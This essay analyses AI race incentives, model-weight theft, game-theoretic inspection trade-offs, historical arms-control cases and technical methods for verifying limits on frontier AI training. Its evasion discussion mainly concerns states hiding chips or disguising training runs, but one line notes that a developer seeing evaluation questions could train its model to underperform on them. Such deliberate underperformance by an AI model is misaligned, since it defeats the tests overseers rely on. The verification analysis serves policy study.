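A country that leads by six months can in principle spend those months on safety without falling behind. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has a 40% chance of losing its model weights to a rival, and that the theft would wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is then 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 months, but its actual lead will be either six months or none, and it may not know which. If the rival had too few chips to make full use of the stolen model and gained only three months, the expected lead would be 4.8 months.

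Nobody knows how likely spying is to succeed. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Some laboratories have tightened their security since. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights can also erase much of a developer's lead.

The leader may conclude that slowing down is too dangerous, because a pause gives thieves more time. If the risk is the same every month, a 40% chance of theft over six months becomes 64% over a year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a leak of a model's weights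 to a foreign power sets off a sprint to copy and enlarge the model instead of a search for better safeguards. A scenario is not evidence that governments would behave this way, but the motive is easy to understand.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

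Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, which falls to zero if a thief closes the gap.

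The opposite argument is that racing mainly helps the thief. In the low-danger game, the United States gets 5 if it races while China holds back, and 3 if both hold back. But if China steals the stronger model, the result is much the same as if both had raced, and the United States gets 1. With a 40% chance of theft, racing is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, still slightly more than the 3 from restraint. If the chance of theft exceeds 50%, racing is worth less than 3, and the United States does better by holding back as long as China does too.

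Recent formal models of AI races rarely include theft. The nearest result concerns publication. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period when AI takes over AI research. The model uses illustrative numbers, partly from the AI Futures Project. If the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule serving their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%.

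Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published its findings about AI capabilities, they would slow to the same pace even without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. A thief who copied everything immediately would similarly remove the leader's reason to race. But the thief would still have a reason to race, because it shares nothing in return and could pull ahead by adding its own secret research to what it stole.

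The two models disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of copying. A single theft puts the rivals level but lets either pull ahead again, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Continuous copying stops the leader from pulling ahead, which is closer to the situation in Gan's model. Stolen weights soon go out of date, and distillation passes on only part of an AI model's ability, after a delay. Theft is therefore more likely to make the leader less cautious, except where a laboratory is so insecure that it expects every new model to be stolen.

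Better security would restore the leading country's advantage, but it might frighten the country behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rivals of an American project to build superintelligence may keep pace through espionage or, if that fails, turn to military force. It cites a war game in which countries losing the race regularly entered direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but a country that could neither catch up nor steal the technology would have few peaceful options outside an agreement.

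### When knowing more about a rival adds danger

Spies also collect information about a rival's progress that would not help anyone build a model. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such information raises the danger. For two teams with *e* = 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The chance rises to 50% if each knows only its own ability, and to about 52% if each knows both. Teams that know they are weak or nearly level with their rival have more reason to cut safety.

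The result depends on the strong assumptions that the race happens only once, the first AI decides everything, and the teams can't make an agreement. When enmity between teams is low and ability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's abilities than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that publicising the result might encourage teams to be secretive.

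Hidden progress becomes a problem once governments try to restrain themselves jointly. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Spying on progress may therefore help sustain an agreement, even though it may make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

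### How much inspection an agreement can bear

Suppose the two countries play the low-danger game repeatedly. Each gets 3 per period if both hold back, 5 for cheating while the other holds back, and 1 if both race. A payoff in the next period counts for 0.8 of one today. In each period, the other country detects cheating with probability *p*, and once it does, both race permanently.

A side that cheats for one period gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the other side notices, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss of 2 each time. Those periods have weights of 0.8, 0.8², 0.8³ and so on, which add up to 4, so the total loss is 8. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if *p* × 8 is at least 2, or *p* ≥ 0.25. Cheating for longer doesn't help, because the cheater faces the same choice again in each period. This is the earlier rule that *p* × *L* must exceed *g*, with *g* = 2 and *L* = 8.

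Now suppose inspection leaks secrets that cost each side *s* per period while the agreement stands. An honest state gets 3 − *s* and a cheat gets 5 − *s*, so the gain from cheating is still 2. But inspections end when the agreement does, so a cheat who is caught loses only (3 − *s*) − 1, or 2 − *s*, in each later period. The total loss is 4(2 − *s*), and keeping the agreement pays only if

*p* ≥ 2 / [4(2 − *s*)] = 1 / [2(2 − *s*)].

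When *s* = 1, inspectors must have at least a 50% chance of catching a breach (*p* ≥ 0.5). When *s* = 1.5, they must catch every breach, and above that no level of detection is enough to deter cheating. Leaks make cheating more attractive because they reduce the value of keeping the agreement.

In practice, closer inspection usually both catches more and leaks more. Suppose *s* = *kp*, where *k* is the cost of the secrets that leak for a given chance of detection. The condition becomes 4*p*(2 − *kp*) ≥ 2, or

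2*kp*² − 4*p* + 1 ≤ 0.

This holds when *p* is between [1 − √(1 − *k*/2)]/*k* and [1 + √(1 − *k*/2)]/*k*, and no higher than 1. If *k* is more than 2, the number under the square root is negative, so no level of inspection works.

| Leakage (*k*) | Chances of detection that sustain the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% to 100% |
| 1 | 29% to 100% |
| 1.5 | 33% to 100% |
| 1.8 | 38% to 73% |
| 2 | Exactly 50% |
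| More than 2 | None |

At *k* = 1.8, a negotiator who demands the most intrusive inspections possible could destroy an agreement that weaker inspections would have sustained.

The calculation assumes that each state will punish a breach it discovers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If a state responds to only half the breaches it finds, the required chance of detection doubles, so with *s* = 1 inspectors would have to catch every breach.

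The leaks would also hurt one side more than the other. American laboratories probably have more secrets worth stealing about training frontier models, while China may be more anxious to hide its chip supply and its security services. If inspection lowered the United States' payoff by 1.6 per period and China's by only 0.5, the agreement would fail because the United States would do better by cheating, however good China's inspectors were. In the high-danger game, neither side would be tempted to cheat, and each would need inspection mainly to confirm that the other saw the danger the same way.

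### Why arms control is rare

Political scientists have studied this conflict between openness and security with more realistic models. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse arms control because inspectors would learn things that could help the other side win a war or an arms race. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

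In one model of arms control, one state can arm secretly while another watches it. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect but may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. An agreement that relies on inspection must allow enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather attack or arm using what it has learned than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. If inspection revealed only whether the first state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

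A state may tolerate a steady leak of secrets that lowers its payoff by 1 each period, but it can't tolerate an inspection that shows its rival where to strike. For AI, the worst outcome might be an inspector learning how to steal a model's weights or disable a data centre.

Coe and Vaynman assume for simplicity that inspection costs nothing and that the watching state may miss cheating but never accuses an honest rival. Their main model also lets only one side arm, though an online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can. False accusations matter more for AI because it is hard to tell what a data centre is computing, and honest states have less reason to stay honest the more often they are punished.

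The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown how little war material it had. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union and the United States both came to see "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites as too dangerous. They settled for narrower inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, along with a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the designs of other missiles.

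Other scholars emphasise motives more than inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that how to check a deal without helping spies matters only once both sides are seriously open to one. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that states also negotiate to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

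Perry World House's objection is currently the most important one for AI. Trump has rejected a slowdown and China puts development first, so perfect inspection would not by itself produce a limit on frontier training. But if either government became more frightened, the two would still be in conflict over inspection.

### Where AI fits

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two factors to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and the second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

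| | Narrow uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s | Possible with spying or limited inspection, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Possible with close inspection, as with nuclear fuel | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found almost no agreements in the "dead zone," where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could reveal too much. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections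 needed to settle such doubts could expose too much about American spacecraft.

Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little else about a country. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, yet West Germany still joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

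Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and access to their inner workings could expose many other military and commercial secrets. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies most clearly to military AI. A limit on all very large training runs would not require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of only military ones. That ban would have been easier to verify, but the economy would have lost cars and trucks. A limit on training would also sacrifice some civilian benefits, though existing models could stay in use.

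Inspectors would still have to tell whether chips were doing a forbidden training run or answering customers' questions, often in data centres that also hold a company's weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that most technical verification tools need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often take their place. That access might keep *p* high, but it would probably also raise *k*. An agreement on frontier training could therefore still work, but only with tools that reveal much less than ordinary inspection would.

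### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work and search every country for secret projects. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls later. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

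Spy cases had already damaged trust. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk, defected in Ottawa in September 1945 with evidence of a spy ring, and the story became public in February 1946. The British physicist Alan Nunn May admitted passing atomic secrets to Moscow and went to prison in May. That August, a new American law sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain.

American officials did not yet know about the most damaging theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but he did not confess until 1950. The Soviet Union copied the design for its first test in 1949, and historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Soviet leaders could therefore expect the American monopoly to be short, so they had less reason to accept Baruch's terms.

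Soviet officials objected to foreign inspectors searching their country, and American intelligence came to worry about inspections too. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report that concluded more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also risk exposing more American secrets.

Espionage probably explains only a small part of the Baruch Plan's failure, and the plan would very likely have failed without it. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while only the United States had bombs.

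### The biological weapons inspections of 2001

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. It is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they consider it flawed because states can't verify compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the protocol.

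The United States had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but some experts thought it came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Drug companies also feared that foreign inspectors would learn how they made their products.

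The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that such fears don't always prevent agreement. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The negotiators agreed to limits, and the United States ratified the treaty in 1997. The draft protocol on biological weapons also let states shield sensitive equipment and information during a visit, but the United States still rejected it.

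The main difference was probably how likely inspectors were to catch cheating. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, while a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs quickly and destroy them before inspectors arrive. American officials therefore saw little benefit to justify the risk of losing secrets. The Bush administration was also wary of multilateral treaties, and it had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty that March. Fear of espionage explains a substantial part of the refusal, but the difficulty of detecting violations explains at least as much.

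### The inspections in Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case of espionage damaging an inspection system. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were plotting a coup. In January 1999, American officials admitted to *The New York Times* that American spies had worked under cover on the teams.

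The inspectors needed to see the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes, also protected him from assassins. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

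American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Suppose, for illustration, that Iraq would block any inspectors 95% of the time if it had hidden weapons, but would block neutral inspectors 20% of the time if it had none. An observer who began with even odds should then be about 83% sure of hidden weapons after a refusal. If the teams contained spies, and Iraq would block them 90% of the time even without hidden weapons, the observer should be only about 51% sure. By using the inspections for espionage, the United States made Iraq's refusals nearly useless as evidence.

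Iraq had also earned suspicion by hiding most of its biological weapons programme for years. The UN learned the programme's full extent only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had little to gain from honesty, because Secretary of State Madeleine Albright suggested in 1997 that sanctions should stay while Saddam ruled. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

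The UN responded to the scandal by creating a new inspection body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections, including some at presidential sites. They ordered Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range of 150 km, but found no evidence that it had resumed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that if openness had not conflicted with security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That seems too strong, given how much access the inspectors had in the final months. Espionage explains much of why the 1990s inspections broke down, but considerably less of why the United States invaded.

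## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Inspectors checking a limit on frontier AI would need to know how many AI chips a state has, where they are, what they are doing, and whether developers tested their models as promised. Inspectors can count chips without learning much else, but finding out what the chips are doing is much more likely to expose a laboratory's secrets.

### What inspectors need to know

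A state that discloses how many AI chips it has reveals how much AI it can train and run. China may want to hide the number because some of its chips are smuggled. A rival that knows where a state's data centres are can send spies there or, in a war, target them with missiles. Information about what the chips are running can reveal a company's training methods and its customers' data, as well as military work in some data centres.

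Testing a model puts secrets at risk on both sides. The developer has to let someone run its model, which could expose the weights. The tester has to supply the questions, and a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons includes answers that no government wants to give away. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to do badly on them.

Baker and colleagues want inspectors to search for undeclared data centres as well as check declared ones, because a state could be honest about the sites it lists while training a forbidden model elsewhere.

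### How the limit decides what inspectors must find

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do, and a training run uses 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 of these chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.5 times as much as GPT-4's training took. A hidden site with only 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

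*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so they deliberately chose a low ceiling. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows to train its V3 model.

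The draft also requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, assuming 50% use and low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. Under the earlier assumptions, the same chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24. A treaty therefore has to specify how to count operations as well as how many to allow.

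*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how visible a site is at different sizes. The table combines its findings with the number of hidden chips a state would need to reach a given ceiling within a year, at 40% use.

| Ceiling on a training run | Hidden chips needed to reach it in a year | How visible such a site is |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
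| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 8,000 | Near the smallest size that analysts can reliably find in satellite images |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 80,000 | Hard to hide, though not impossible |

Of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, one sets the ceiling at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Inspectors could check a ceiling of 10^27 far more easily, but it would allow training runs twice the estimated size of Grok 4's. A ceiling of 10^24 would stop nearly all frontier training, but a state could break it with equipment that nobody can recognise from outside. That ceiling is also below the scale that Baker and colleagues claim to cover, thousands of chips running for months.

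Any ceiling becomes harder to check over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. To block the same abilities, a ceiling of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 in just over four years, and inspectors would have to find sites a hundredth of the size. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. That ban would be even harder to check, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could do some of the work.

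### Finding the chips

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Large data centres, and sometimes secret plans | Little, unless spies enter computers | In use |
| Chip records | Chips missing from declared sites | A state's total computing power | Partly in use |
| Inspections | False counts and undeclared equipment | The site's layout and possibly its code | Ready if governments agree |
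| Devices on or beside chips | Forbidden training | Only the answer, if they work as intended | Mostly years away |
| Recomputing samples | False training records | Weights, data and code, unless a secure site protects them | Needs research and secure sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever the person knows | Ready if governments agree |

National technical means are satellites, signals interception and other remote collection that a state runs without the other side's permission. Large data centres show up in satellite images mainly because of their cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

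The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mostly from one computer program, by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but a government could also hide a site underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal them.

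Electricity records are another clue, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips. Inspectors would also need help from the local power company, and a cheating state could refuse it or falsify the records.

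Inspectors can use chip records to look for undeclared chips. Manufacturers give each chip a serial number, and a register records its packaging, sale and installation. Inspectors then compare how many chips were made with how many are at declared sites. Tracking is easier because few companies make the essential parts. Only three, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Under the MIRI draft, each state would list its clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

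Chips already in use are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even a 1% error in the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China would amount to 11,200 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 26 days.

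An honest register could also embarrass the state that submits it. China would have to list smuggled chips, in effect admitting that its companies had evaded American export controls. It would probably do so only if Washington promised not to use the list against those companies or their suppliers.

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors visit a declared site, count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras to show whether any chips leave. For suspected hidden sites, the MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

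Twenty inspections a year is not many if the clues are poor. If analysts examined 10,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would need five years to rule out the 100 wrongly flagged buildings. The draft also requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

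Inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its network, see code on a screen or plant a listening device. The MIRI draft forbids them to take away data or storage devices and allows lighter checks at sensitive sites. These limits would make inspections more acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but would also weaken checks where a government would most likely hide a secret project.

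### Finding out what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of device that could help inspectors tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work.

Some of the tools are inside the chip. Secure boot allows the chip to run only software that carries an approved digital signature, so that software could keep a reliable log of the chip's work. Confidential computing encrypts the work in progress, which stops even the machine's owner from reading it. Many chips already have some version of these features, but their makers designed them to stop ordinary hackers. A government with physical control of the chip, or influence over its manufacturer, is a much stronger opponent.

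A network tap sits beside the chips and copies the data that passes between them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, so their traffic differs from that of chips running a model for customers. The tap compares the traffic with the work the operator declared. Sensors can also measure a data centre's power use to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Inspectors could add taps and sensors to existing data centres, but an operator might disguise forbidden training so that its traffic or power use matches what inspectors expect.

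Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The link could carry text answers to customers, but it would be too slow for the updates that chips must exchange during large-scale training. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

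In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a way to fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre's clusters. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Inspectors can use it to check a copy of the data later, but they can't reconstruct the data from it. The method takes fingerprints at the clusters' link to the outside world, so it doesn't need a device on every chip or server. Inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether the work complied with the rules.

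*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring and physical inspection among the methods governments could use now. The methods a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and proof of what a model was trained on, still require research. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected the best versions to take two to five years.

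Inspectors can check a training run by recomputing samples of it, much as financial auditors check a sample of transactions. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with the data and code for each stretch of the run. It gives inspectors a fingerprint of each file at the time, so it can't alter the files later without detection. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, 50 random checks would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of catching at least one.

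The results rarely match perfectly, because chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Inspectors must tolerate these small differences, so a cheater could try to hide changes within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also want tests that detect data and code made to fool the audit.

An audit of declared training doesn't show what else the chips did, so inspectors also have to account for the remaining chip time. Since 10,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, an error of just over 3% in that accounting could hide a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Auditing the declared training requires the weights, data and code, so inspectors would have to repeat the training in a small data centre that both sides guard and neither can secretly copy from.

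Inspectors testing a model need to know that it is the same one the developer is using. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only software both sides have approved. The developer would not see the questions, the tester would not see the weights, and a fingerprint could confirm that the weights match those in use. Nvidia's chips already offer such protection, but it may not hold against a determined state. Even with better security, researchers don't yet know how to test for many dangerous properties.

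### Asking the people involved

A secret training project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps only hundreds are essential to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many suddenly changed jobs. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that forbids reporting a violation.

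If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the first senior scientist to describe it to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected only in 1989, more than 15 years after the programme began. As AI takes over more research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

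Interviews can expose trade secrets unrelated to the agreement, unless the parties agree on the questions in advance. The Chinese government might also see an American offer of asylum to Chinese engineers as an attempt to recruit spies.

Baker and colleagues recommend using six methods together: features on chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 20% chance of revealing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. That is well above the 25% needed in the simplest version of the earlier game. But the methods can fail together. For example, eighty chips on a military base, run by a few loyal officers, could escape detection by satellites, inspectors and whistleblowers.

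### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

Arms-control inspectors have long had to check compliance without learning too much. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors at a missile factory's gate could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the vehicles or the factory.

Nuclear warheads are harder to check without revealing secrets. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but a full measurement of its radiation could reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which show the inspector only a green or red light. A detector measures the radiation, and a computer compares the result with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002.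 Britain and Norway began jointly developing a version in 2007, but no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier.

A similar device in a data centre could examine traffic or training records and report only whether every run had stayed below the ceiling. Each yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so a thousand answers would give away at most 1,000 bits, far too few to copy a model's weights. But inspectors could learn other things by choosing their questions cleverly, since ten answers are enough to place a number in one of 1,024 ranges. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

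Either side might also rig the device. The inspected state could worry about a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors about a light that turned green even if the state was cheating, so each would have good reason to distrust a device the other had built alone. One solution is to publish a joint design and build several identical copies. Each side picks some at random and takes them apart to look for changes, and inspectors use the rest. The devices then stay at the site so that nobody can carry out data stored inside them.

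Simple electronics make this easier. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers had no reason to plant a flaw that would help someone cheat at nuclear inspections decades later, and experts can examine its relatively large circuits. But it is far too slow to analyse a modern data centre's traffic. Fast chips come from a few factories, mostly TSMC's, and are much harder to inspect. Baker and colleagues therefore call for research into ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design.

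The nuclear comparison has another limit. Physical laws determine the radiation plutonium emits, so a state can't easily make another metal imitate it, but an operator can rewrite software to make forbidden training look like permitted work. An information barrier for AI would therefore need regular updates, and both sides would have to examine each one for hidden changes.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

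Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to satisfy American export rules at the time, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. In between, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smuggling. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export.

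In one common design, a server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply returns within two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than 200 km from the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer that way. But someone who extracted the key could put it in another device close to the server. The check reveals the chip's rough location and nothing about its work.

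On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" (hidden ways into the chip) in the H20. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator published no technical evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* noted that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law.

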